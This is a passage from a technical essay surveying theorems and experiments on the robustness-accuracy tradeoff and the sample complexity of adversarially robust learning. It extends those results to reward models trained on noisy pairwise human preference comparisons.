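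- The correct label stays the same when the weak features change. After the attack, an input labeled +1 has the weak features of a typical input labeled −1, and an ideal judge who saw only the features would choose −1. The label is still +1 because the task's definition says so.

The last of these is the easiest to overlook. In a real task, we can call the old label correct only if something outside the model's input justifies it, such as a person still seeing a dog.

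The bound limits every classifier but doesn't determine which one training will find, so Tsipras and colleagues analyzed a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to keep examples well away from its decision boundary. If the strong feature is right at most 97.5% of the time, ordinary training gives a standard accuracy of at least 99% and a robust accuracy of at most 1%. Adversarial training against shifts of at least $2\eta$ puts no weight on the weak features, and both accuracies equal $p$. In this task, the brittle features therefore contain information found nowhere else, and ordinary training uses it, as premise 2 claims.

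### Image classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image datasets do not force a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. They call data $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They prove that for such data, some classifier has both perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against changes of up to $r$.

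The classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible input. If an adversary moves a picture of a dog by less than $r$, the altered picture is less than $r$ from the set of dog pictures. Every other class was at least $2r$ away and is still more than $r$ away, so the classifier still labels the picture "dog".

To see whether real classes are this far apart, Yang and colleagues measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They left out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

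| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

All four distances are more than twice the attack size, and distances from test images to training images gave the same result. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff in image classification is not intrinsic.

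These distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because data from the artificial task would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, two examples with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, 50 times the adversary's shift of 0.08. Yet the theorem applies in full to that task. Random inputs with thousands of features are usually far apart even when the distributions they come from overlap heavily.

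Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a sample don't establish what is possible for the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should still be possible. In the artificial task, though, any realistic test set also lacks close pairs, and only a classifier built around those particular test examples could be both accurate and robust on them.

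*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler reason to doubt that image classifiers must trade accuracy for robustness. Researchers usually choose attacks that alter images in ways people can't notice. People therefore classify both the original and the altered images correctly, which shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists. The argument assumes that the attacks don't fool people, which is not quite true for CIFAR-10.

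If a good classifier exists, a large gap between training and test performance may help explain why training doesn't find it. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.5% of altered training images but only 43.5% of altered test images. On unaltered test images it scored 83.5%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training.

They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. With TRADES, a robust training method, dropout raised standard accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, with standard accuracy rising from 85.6% to 86.4% and robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%. Since both measures rose together, at least part of the original loss in accuracy was not necessary for robustness.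 *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalizing from training images to new ones, and stresses the amount of training data.

### A tradeoff that comes from too few examples

Raghunathan and colleagues show how too little data can produce a tradeoff even when the best predictor makes no errors, with or without an adversary. Their simplest example is a linear regression with three inputs. The true rule is $y=x_1+x_3$, so the correct weights are $(1,0,1)$. The training set has one example, $(0,0,1)$, with target 1.

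Many sets of weights fit this example. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is $(0,0,1)$. Robust training then adds an altered version of the example, $(1,1,0)$. The true rule gives both versions the same target, 1, so the new label is correct. The smallest weights that fit both examples are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$.

The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to ½, but the error in the second has risen from 0 to ½. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the expected squared errors on new unaltered inputs are

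$$\text{ordinary training: }\lambda_1,\qquad\qquad \text{robust training: }\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{4}.$$

Robust training does worse whenever $\lambda_2>3\lambda_1$. For example, if $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=9$, the error rises from 1 to 2.5. Adding a correct example makes the predictor worse here because the preference for small weights spreads the new information equally over two inputs when only one of them matters.

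Adding one more example, $(1,0,0)$ with target 1, leaves the correct weights as the only solution, and the error falls to zero. In general, robust training can't raise the standard error in this setting once the examples determine every weight.

A second example is closer to how people picture overfitting. The true function is a staircase, and most of the training points lie on a few of its steps. Ordinary training fits a straight line through them, which is roughly right everywhere. Robust training also has to fit small changes around each point, so its curve is flat near those points but badly wrong on the steps with few points. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier version of the work, notes that with training points along the whole staircase, the robust curve would beat the straight line.

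Raghunathan and colleagues saw the same trend on CIFAR-10, where the gap in standard accuracy between standard and adversarial training narrowed as they used more labeled images. Unlabeled images helped too. But more data may not narrow the gap steadily. They discuss concurrent work by Min and colleagues (2020), who found that against a weak adversary the gap first widens with more data and then disappears, while against a strong one it persists even with infinite data. A developer who doubles a small dataset and sees the gap widen therefore can't conclude that the tradeoff is permanent.

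Whether robust training lowers standard accuracy also depends on the perturbation set. Raghunathan and colleagues let the adversary rotate CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about 10% of their width. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%, and standard accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### An exact tradeoff in linear regression

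Linear regression can also have a tradeoff that no amount of data removes. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) assumes that $y=x^\top\theta_0$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The adversary may move $x$ by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$.

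For a predictor with weights $\theta$, let $e=y-x^\top\theta$ be the error on an unaltered input. As in the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues, the adversary can increase the size of this error by up to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$. The expected squared errors without and with an adversary are then

$$S=\mathbb E[e^2]=\sigma^2+\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

$$A=\mathbb E\big[(|e|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2\big]=S+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\|\theta\|\sqrt S+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

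The middle term of $A$ uses the fact that a normally distributed error with variance $S$ has an average size of $\sqrt{2S/\pi}$.

$S$ is smallest at the true weights, $\theta=\theta_0$. $A$ also grows with the size of the weights, because larger weights give the adversary more leverage. Javanmard and colleagues prove that the best compromises all shrink the true weights by a common factor $c$. If $\sigma=1$, $\|\theta_0\|=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the formulas give:

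| Fraction of the true weights kept ($c$) | Standard error $S$ | Adversarial error $A$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Shrinking the weights further makes both errors worse. These figures assume the learner knows the true weights, so they are limits on the tradeoff any algorithm can achieve, however much data it has. Javanmard and colleagues also prove that adversarial training approaches these limits as the number of examples per parameter grows.

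The formulas also show that the tradeoff depends on noise. The middle term of $A$ multiplies the adversary's leverage by the existing error. Without noise, the true weights would have no error, and for $\varepsilon=0.5$ they would minimize both $S$ and $A$, so there would be no tradeoff. This dependence will matter again for comparisons because preference labels are noisy.

The adversary in this setting can also move $x$ in the direction of $\theta_0$, which changes the true rule's value while the target stays at the old value. Raghunathan and colleagues allow only changes that preserve the true rule's value. That difference, along with the absence of noise, is why the two analyses of linear regression lead to such different conclusions about infinite data.

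The two studies also differ on small samples. Javanmard and colleagues find that a moderate amount of adversarial training reduces the standard error when there are fewer examples than parameters. With ten examples per parameter, the benefit almost disappears, and stronger adversarial training quickly raises the error. This is probably because penalizing large weights keeps the model from overfitting to noise in a small sample, and a large sample needs less protection. In the example by Raghunathan and colleagues, there is no noise to overfit, and adding altered examples pushes the weights in a harmful direction. So whether adversarial training helps or hurts on a small dataset depends on the task.

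### Distribution, sample or method

A drop in accuracy after robust training can therefore come from the distribution, the sample or the method.

| Source of the tradeoff | What is missing | Example | Does more data remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | A classifier that is both accurate and robust | The tasks of Tsipras and colleagues and of Javanmard and colleagues | No |
| Sample | Enough examples to identify such a classifier | The three-input regression | Yes, though it may grow first |
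| Method | A model or training procedure that can find it | The networks that improved with dropout | Not reliably |

A model that is too simple also belongs under "method". Raghunathan and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran (2019) on tasks where an accurate and robust classifier exists but is too complex for the kind of model in use. A larger model would help on such tasks, but even infinite data would not.

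The categories can overlap. The gains that Yang and colleagues report could count under either sample or method, because dropout improved generalization from a fixed sample and more images might have done the same. The gains don't fit under distribution, because a model already at the limit set by the distribution could not improve in both standard and robust accuracy at once.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds internal representations from an image generator as an extra training signal. On CIFAR-10, this raised standard accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17% and robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%. The earlier model was evidently short of the best achievable combination of the two. A tradeoff may still exist at that limit, because a model that hasn't reached it can improve on both measures even if, once there, it could only gain robustness by losing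 accuracy.

For reward models, premise 2 is a lasting obstacle only if the tradeoff comes from the distribution itself. If it comes from having too small a sample, it is another consequence of the data shortage in premise 3. If it comes from the method, a better procedure could remove it without new comparisons.

### The gap on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is the best example of how much accuracy robust models still lose after years of work. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The top model has a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced this model, which was trained on 300 million artificial images. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of robust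 networks, still described it as the state of the art in October 2026.

Robust accuracy measured with any particular attack is only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy. The second model on the leaderboard scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which looks like a record, but only 73.10% under a stronger attack.

The best ordinary models get 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right, so the top robust model scores almost six points lower. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made this comparison for all 98 models on the leaderboard and found an average loss of 12.0 points. Some of that loss arises because some robust models use older or smaller networks. When Bunzel compared each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. About half of the models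 across all the leaderboards Bunzel studied had only an approximate match, but on CIFAR-10 the models with exact matches had a similar loss of 7.9 points.

Robustness reduces accuracy less when the adversary is weaker. When the total Euclidean change to an image was limited to 0.5, robust models were on average 3.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than similar ordinary networks. The most robust model slightly outscored its ordinary counterpart, though the two were only approximately matched. This fits the artificial task, where robustness and accuracy no longer conflict if the adversary's budget is small enough.

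Part of the remaining shortfall in robust accuracy comes from the attacks themselves. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people altered images that had fooled their best model and estimated that people would reach only about 90% accuracy on attacked images. In roughly one case in ten, the alteration had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one altered image labeled "horse". Classifiers shouldn't be expected to give the original labels for such images, which violate the assumption that an allowed change preserves the correct answer.

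That accounts for about 10 of the 26 points between the top model's robust accuracy and 100%. To explain the other 16, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to results from many training runs with different model sizes, amounts of data and image quality. These curves also level off near 90%. The researchers predict that, even with unlimited training images, current methods would need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to match people, roughly a billion times as many as the top model used. More images alone would not close the gap with any realistic amount of computation, so the gap probably comes from the training methods and network designs as well as the sample.

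## When robust learning needs more data

Premise 3 is that learning not to rely on brittle features takes more clean comparisons than exist. Its main support is a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues about a task that a learner can solve from a single example without an adversary. With an adversary, the same task can take many more examples, and the number needed grows with the number of features.

### The Gaussian model

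The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d$ features:

$$x_j = y\mu_j+\sigma g_j,\qquad g_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The learner does not know the means $\mu_j$, which are typically about 1 in size. The noise $\sigma$ can be much larger. The adversary can shift each feature by up to $\varepsilon$.

A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results:

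$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

Multiplying an example from either class by its label gives a noisy copy of the means. The learner then classifies a new input by the sign of the weighted sum $w^\top x$.

Schmidt and colleagues prove three results for noise on the order of $d^{1/4}$:

- Averaging gets a standard error of at most 1% from one example.
- Averaging gets a robust error of at most 1% from a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, for $\varepsilon$ up to ¼.
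- With fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learner has an expected robust error close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

### A case with a million features

Suppose $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $\sigma=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, and the means come from a standard normal distribution, as in the proof of the third result. The adversary's shift is a fortieth of the noise in each feature. A classifier that used the true means as weights would classify almost every attacked input correctly, so a robust classifier exists.

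After $n$ examples, each weight equals the true mean plus an error of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The weights themselves then have a typical size of $q=\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$. On a new input, the score $y\,w^\top x$ is positive when the classifier is right, and for large $d$ it has

$$\text{mean}\approx d,\qquad \text{standard deviation}\approx\sigma q\sqrt d,\qquad \text{loss under attack}\approx\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\varepsilon q d.$$

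With one example, $q$ is about 20. The mean score is 1,000,000 and its standard deviation is about 400,000, so the score is positive 99.4% of the time without an attack. The attack subtracts about 8,000,000 from the score.

As with the digit classifier, the adversary's small shifts add up and their effect grows with $d$, while noise in the new input partly cancels and grows only with $\sqrt d$. After one example, nearly all of each weight is estimation error. These errors mostly average out on ordinary inputs, but the adversary can choose each shift to match the sign of the estimated weight, so the errors add up too.

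| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| 75 | 100.0% | 47% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 99.2% |

More examples shrink the errors in the weights. The attack stops reversing the average score once $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon q<1$, which takes 76 examples here. For small $\varepsilon$, the condition is roughly $n>0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$ in this setting, the number of examples needed grows as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

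The published theorem uses much more conservative constants. It guarantees a robust error of 1% with $64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, provided $\sigma$ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$. For a million features and $\varepsilon=1/4$, that is 4,000 examples, but a more detailed version of the same theorem needs only two. The theorem is therefore a better guide to how the number of examples needed grows than to how many a real task needs.

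The ratio of robust to standard data requirements also changes with the noise. If $\sigma$ is 100 instead of 20, averaging needs about 570 examples for 99% standard accuracy and about 6,600 for 99% robust accuracy, so the ratio falls from about 100 to about 12. A large ratio in a task that one example can solve therefore doesn't imply an equally large ratio in a task that is hard even without the robustness requirement.

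### Why a better learner cannot avoid the problem

The lower bound holds even for learners with unlimited computing power, because its proof compares the information available from the examples with the information the adversary can erase.

1. After seeing $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of the means is $m=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,w$, the average shrunk toward zero.
2. Given those examples, a new positive input has a normal distribution centered on $m$. A new negative input has the same distribution centered on $-m$.
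3. If no entry of $m$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, the adversary can subtract $m$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes are then centered on zero and look exactly alike.
4. Every classifier is then wrong half the time on average.

The entries of $m$ have variance $n/(\sigma^2+n)$, which gives the exact form of the bound:

$$\text{expected robust error}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,P\!\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\max_j|v_j|\le\varepsilon\right],\qquad v_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

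The logarithm appears because the largest of $d$ normal variables is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$. In the million-feature case, every learner has a robust error of at least 49.7% with three examples and 30% with four. With five, the lower bound is below 0.1%, which is too low to be informative. Averaging needs about 100 examples, but the bound does not rule out a better learner that needs only ten or twenty.

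Unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' task, where the adversary overpowers the true signal, more data helps here because the adversary erases only what the learner has learned so far.

The adversary in this proof applies one fixed shift to each class, regardless of the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their bound therefore also applies when the class means move by up to $\varepsilon$ between training and testing. A learner with too few examples can fail after a small change in the data, even without an attack.

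### A task where a threshold removes the gap

In the Bernoulli model, a second task by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the correct label with probability $½+\tau$. With a million features and $\tau=0.039$, each feature matches the label only 53.9% of the time, yet a single training example is enough for a standard classification error of at most 1%.

In this setting, if the adversary can shift each feature by more than $3\tau$, or about 0.12, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one in six, even with unlimited data. Against shifts comparable to $\tau$, a linear classifier can achieve low robust error, but learning one takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

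A small change solves the problem: before computing the weighted sum, the classifier replaces each feature with +1 if it is positive or zero and −1 if it is negative. A shift smaller than 1 doesn't change a feature's sign, so this step recovers the original input exactly. The robust error then equals the standard error, and one example is enough for both.

A peer reviewer of the paper by Schmidt and colleagues called the thresholding result "a bit trivial", but it shows that a gap proved for linear classifiers can disappear for a slightly different model. No thresholding step closes the gap in the Gaussian model, because the features are continuous and the lower bound also covers nonlinear classifiers.

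Experiments on images show both patterns. Most pixels in MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images that a network needed to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10's color photographs. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images of house numbers, standard accuracy leveled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

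For text, the equivalent of a threshold would be a step that maps every paraphrase of a response to the same standard form. A reward model that scored only the standard form would give every paraphrase the same score. Such a step is much harder to build than one that rounds a pixel, because it has to detect when two responses mean the same thing.

### Bounds that hold for every distribution

The Gaussian and Bernoulli results each concern one family of distributions. Learning theorists more often study how many examples are enough, under *any* distribution, to do nearly as well as the best classifier in a given class. The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, $v$, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $v$.

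Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a finite VC dimension $v$ is also enough for robust learning, whatever the perturbation set. But the learner may have to be "improper", meaning it can output a classifier from outside the class. A proper learner, which must choose one from inside, can fail even when $v=1$ and the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

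The proof constructs a class of classifiers that are all correct on the task's ordinary inputs. Each member is wrong on some altered inputs, but no two are wrong on the same one. The training sample shows only some of the inputs a classifier must handle robustly, so a learner that picks one member is likely to pick one that is wrong on altered versions of the others. A majority vote of any three members makes no errors, because at most one of them is wrong on any altered input. The vote is not a member of the class, so only an improper learner can use it.

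This failure may be rare in practice. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a proper learner succeeds if both the original class and a second class have finite VC dimension. The second class contains, for each classifier, the set of inputs on which a small change can alter its answer. The paper suggests that most natural classes meet this condition.

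The 2019 guarantee for improper learners sometimes required a number of examples exponential in $v$. Two papers from 2026 removed that cost. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced the requirement to a multiple of $v$ for tasks where some classifier in the class has no robust error. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same and extended it to tasks where every classifier makes errors. To come within $\alpha$ of the best robust error in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a learner needs at most a constant times

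$$\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha}\;\text{ examples if the best robust error is zero,}\qquad \frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2}\;\text{ otherwise.}$$

These are the same rates as for ordinary learning, so in the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method keeps each training example with probability ½, trains a classifier adversarially on the examples it kept, repeats this for many random subsets, and takes a majority vote. If the classifiers trained without a certain example get it wrong under attack by majority vote, at least half of them must be wrong on the same altered version, while every classifier trained with the example gets it right. A classifier's errors therefore indicate which examples it was trained without. A class with a small VC dimension can produce only a limited number of error patterns, so the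 vote can fail in this way on at most $60v$ examples, however large the training set is. This bound assumes that the best robust error is zero.

This approach requires more computation. Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner that can use the class only through adversarial training must run that training at least $2^{v+1}-1$ times, however many examples it has. For $v=10$, that is 2,047 runs. Many natural classes need far fewer. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained neural networks would improve robustness in practice.

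These results are consistent with the Gaussian lower bound. Linear classifiers on a million features have a VC dimension of about a million, so in the worst case both ordinary and robust learning require on the order of a million examples. The Gaussian distribution is far easier. Ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning by averaging needs about 100, which is a large gap even though both numbers are well below the general bound.

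For premise 3, this means a shortage cannot follow from robustness alone and must come from something specific to preference data. But the new bounds don't guarantee that existing comparisons are enough. Neural networks with billions of parameters have VC dimensions far larger than the number of comparisons in any human preference dataset, so a bound proportional to $v$ is of no practical use for them.

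Requiring less robustness can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers classifiers that must withstand all but a small fraction of the allowed changes. For some hypothesis classes, this takes no more data than ordinary learning, even though withstanding every change takes far more. A reward model that only has to handle typical rewordings may therefore need fewer comparisons than one that has to withstand a search for the worst rewording.

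### Bounds based on fitting noise

Rademacher complexity measures how well the models in a class can fit random noise. For a class of loss functions $h$ and $n$ training examples, it is

$$\mathcal R=\mathbb E_s\left[\sup_h\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\right],$$

where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. If this number is small, a low training loss implies a low loss on new data. The adversarial version replaces each loss with its largest value over the perturbation set.

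Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first bound on the adversarial version for deep networks. They compare it with an existing bound for ordinary training:

$$\text{ordinary: } \frac{B\sqrt l\,\prod_j M_j}{\sqrt n},\qquad \text{adversarial: } \frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}\,\prod_j M_j}{\sqrt n},$$

leaving out constants. Here $B$ limits the size of the inputs, $l$ is the number of layers, $h$ is now the width of the network, and $M_j$ limits the size of the weights in layer $j$. The extra factor of $h$ may come from the method of proof, since the best lower bound that Xiao and colleagues found doesn't include it. In that lower bound, the adversary's only effect is to replace $B$ with $B+\varepsilon$.

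So robustness may add very little to the amount of data needed when the limits on the weights are fixed, but training affects how large the weights are. In the experiments, adversarial training consistently produced larger weights relative to the margin by which networks got examples right. Networks with larger weights by this measure also had a bigger drop in robust accuracy from training images to test images.

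Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, also derived bounds of the same order as those for ordinary learning. Their bound on the robust error is a stricter training loss plus terms that shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. The stricter loss reaches zero only when every training example has a score at least twice the amount the adversary can remove. The bound guarantees little if no model in the class can meet that standard.

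For linear classifiers, Bertolace and colleagues can remove $d$ from the bound by limiting the lengths of the inputs and the weight vector. This is reasonable for images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. In the Gaussian model, however, an input's length grows with $\sqrt d$ and is about 20,000 in the million-feature case, so the number of features still matters.

### How more data can widen a gap

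The gap in ordinary performance between robust and standard models can widen with more data before it closes, if it closes at all. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) explains why, using a version of the Gaussian model with every weight limited to between −1 and 1. The loss on an example is $-y\,w^\top x$, so a higher score for the correct class always lowers the loss.

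Ordinary training gives each feature a weight of +1 or −1, matching the sign of its average in the training data. Adversarial training does the same, but gives a feature zero weight if its average is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, because the adversary could flip its sign.

Take a single feature with a true mean of 1, a noise level of 2 and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The expected gap in test loss between the two models is about 0.01 after one example, 0.11 after 16 and 0.006 after 100:

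- After one example, an average below 0.5 in size has the wrong sign almost as often as the right one, so dropping the feature costs little.
- After 16 examples, such an average usually has the right sign, and dropping the feature loses real information.
- After 100 examples, the average is rarely that small, so the two models nearly always agree.

If $\varepsilon$ is larger than the true mean, adversarial training eventually drops the feature for good, and the gap grows toward a limit. Chen and colleagues prove that both patterns hold in general for the Gaussian model and that a similar one holds for a version of the Bernoulli model.

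This gap in loss need not appear in accuracy, though. In the million-feature case, about 38% of the true means are smaller than 0.5. With unlimited data, adversarial training under Chen and colleagues' rules would drop those features, and the gap in loss would never close. Yet both models would classify practically every unaltered input correctly, because the remaining features are more than enough.

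The distribution of the inputs also matters. In simulations of regression with one feature, Chen and colleagues found that the gap kept widening with more data for normally distributed inputs, even when $\varepsilon$ was only 0.05. For whole-number inputs with a mean of 6, the gap shrank with more data for $\varepsilon$ up to 6.

### What counts as a dimension in a language model

The Gaussian lower bound may not apply to reward models even when $d$ is large. The bound averages over all possible means, so it limits learners that must work for any of them. A learner with prior information about the mean can succeed with fewer samples. Schmidt and colleagues mention this possibility for images, and add that real data may have less noise than their model. A reward model gets at least some prior information from the language model it is built on. The theorem also assumes correct labels, which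 human comparisons often lack.

The bound also holds for more complicated distributions that contain the Gaussian problem. To extend it to language this way, someone would have to show that preferences depend on many weak, independent features, that the learner doesn't initially know their directions, and that an adversary can shift each one separately without changing the meaning. The last condition is doubtful because rewording a sentence changes many of a model's internal features at once, in combinations the adversary can't freely choose.

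Limiting the adversary in this way can greatly increase robust accuracy. Suppose the adversary in the million-feature case can shift only 1% of the features, but can choose the ones with the largest weights. After a single training example, averaging has a robust accuracy of about 96%, compared with practically zero when the adversary can shift all the features.

Even if the other conditions held, it is unclear what $d$ should be. For a reward model with eight billion parameters and a final layer 4,096 numbers wide, both common sizes, the candidates include:

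| What $d$ counts | $d$ | $\sqrt d$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Directions that carry most of the variation in the final layer (hypothetical) | 58 | 8 |
| Numbers in the final layer | 4,096 | 64 |
| Parameters | 8,000,000,000 | 89,000 |

The width of the final layer would be a natural choice if developers trained only the linear layer that produces the score. Usually they train the rest of the network too, so the features can also change. The total number of parameters is too large a figure, because many parameters may barely affect the score.

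The first row uses an "effective dimension", which counts directions according to how much the data vary along them. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$, one common definition is

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

If 50 of the 4,096 directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have a variance of 0.001, the effective dimension is about 58. This figure could be too low for robust learning, because a direction along which ordinary responses hardly vary adds almost nothing to $d_{\text{eff}}$, yet an adversary may still be able to push a response far along it. A useful measurement would have to include how far allowed rewordings move a response in each direction, and there seems to be no such published measurement for a reward model.

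## Carrying the theorems over to noisy comparisons

The theorems of Schmidt and colleagues and of Tsipras and colleagues concern single inputs with correct labels, whereas a reward model learns from pairs of responses, many of them with unreliable labels. Adapting the theorems to a linear reward model takes only a few lines. The calculations below without a cited source are original applications of the theorems, not published results.

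### The robust margin of a comparison

Suppose a reward model scores each response with a weighted sum of $d$ features, using weights $w$. For two responses A and B, let $z$ be A's features minus B's. Let $y$ be +1 if the annotator preferred A and −1 if the annotator preferred B. The model ranks the pair correctly when $y\,w^\top z>0$.

An adversary who can shift each feature of one response by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower this quantity by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, as with the digit classifier. An adversary who can alter both responses can lower the chosen one's score and raise the rejected one's, which doubles the loss. The ranking survives the attack when

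$$y\,w^\top z-k\varepsilon\|w\|_1>0,\qquad k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the adversary can alter one response}\\ 2 & \text{if it can alter both.}\end{cases}$$

A comparison is therefore an ordinary classification problem with input $z$ and an adversary of strength $k\varepsilon$.

Both values of $k$ occur in practice. The word-level attacks of Tamber and colleagues edit only the rejected response. One of their training methods, however, perturbs the internal vector for every word fragment in the prompt and both responses. (It limits the overall length of the change, not the change to each feature, so the penalty takes a different form.)

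In the million-feature task with $\varepsilon=0.5$, averaging needs 76 comparisons to keep an attack on one response from reversing the average score, and about 700 if the adversary can alter both responses. With $\varepsilon=0.7$ and both responses open to attack, no number of comparisons is enough for averaging.

### The Gaussian task as a Bradley-Terry model

If each feature difference has mean $y\mu_j$ and normally distributed noise of size $\sigma$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the annotator preferred A:

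$$P(y=+1\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w_*^\top z}},\qquad w_*=\frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is exactly a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, so the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every method of learning this reward from such comparisons, with $k\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

The million-feature version is a poor picture of human preferences, though. Its true score gaps are around 5,000, so annotators would practically never disagree. A more realistic version has 4,096 features and so much noise that even the true weights predict only 75% of the labels. Score gaps are then around 1. If the adversary can alter one response, with $\varepsilon$ again half the typical size of a mean, averaging gives:

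| | Limit with unlimited data | Four fifths of the way from guessing to the limit | Comparisons needed to get there |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard accuracy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 14,000 |
| Robust accuracy | 65.7% | 62.6% | 29,000 |

Robust learning now takes about twice as much data as ordinary learning, compared with about 100 times as much in the million-feature task. When labels are this hard to predict, even ordinary learning requires removing most of the estimation error that an adversary would exploit. This result covers only one artificial family of tasks and one size of adversary, but it suggests that a shortage of comparisons would reduce standard accuracy almost as much as robust accuracy.

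### What random errors cost

In that model, labels are hard to predict because the responses are close. Annotators also make plain mistakes. Suppose each recorded label $\tilde y$ is wrong with probability $q$, regardless of the comparison. Then

$$\mathbb E[\tilde y z]=(1-2q)\,\mathbb E[yz].$$

The average signal is multiplied by $1-2q$, while the noise in each feature stays about the same. Averaging $n$ comparisons reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio takes $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many comparisons.

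| Correct labels | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect labels | How often two such labels would agree |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1.6 times | 82.0% |
| 85% | 2.0 times | 74.5% |
| 75% | 4.0 times | 62.5% |
| 65% | 11.1 times | 54.5% |

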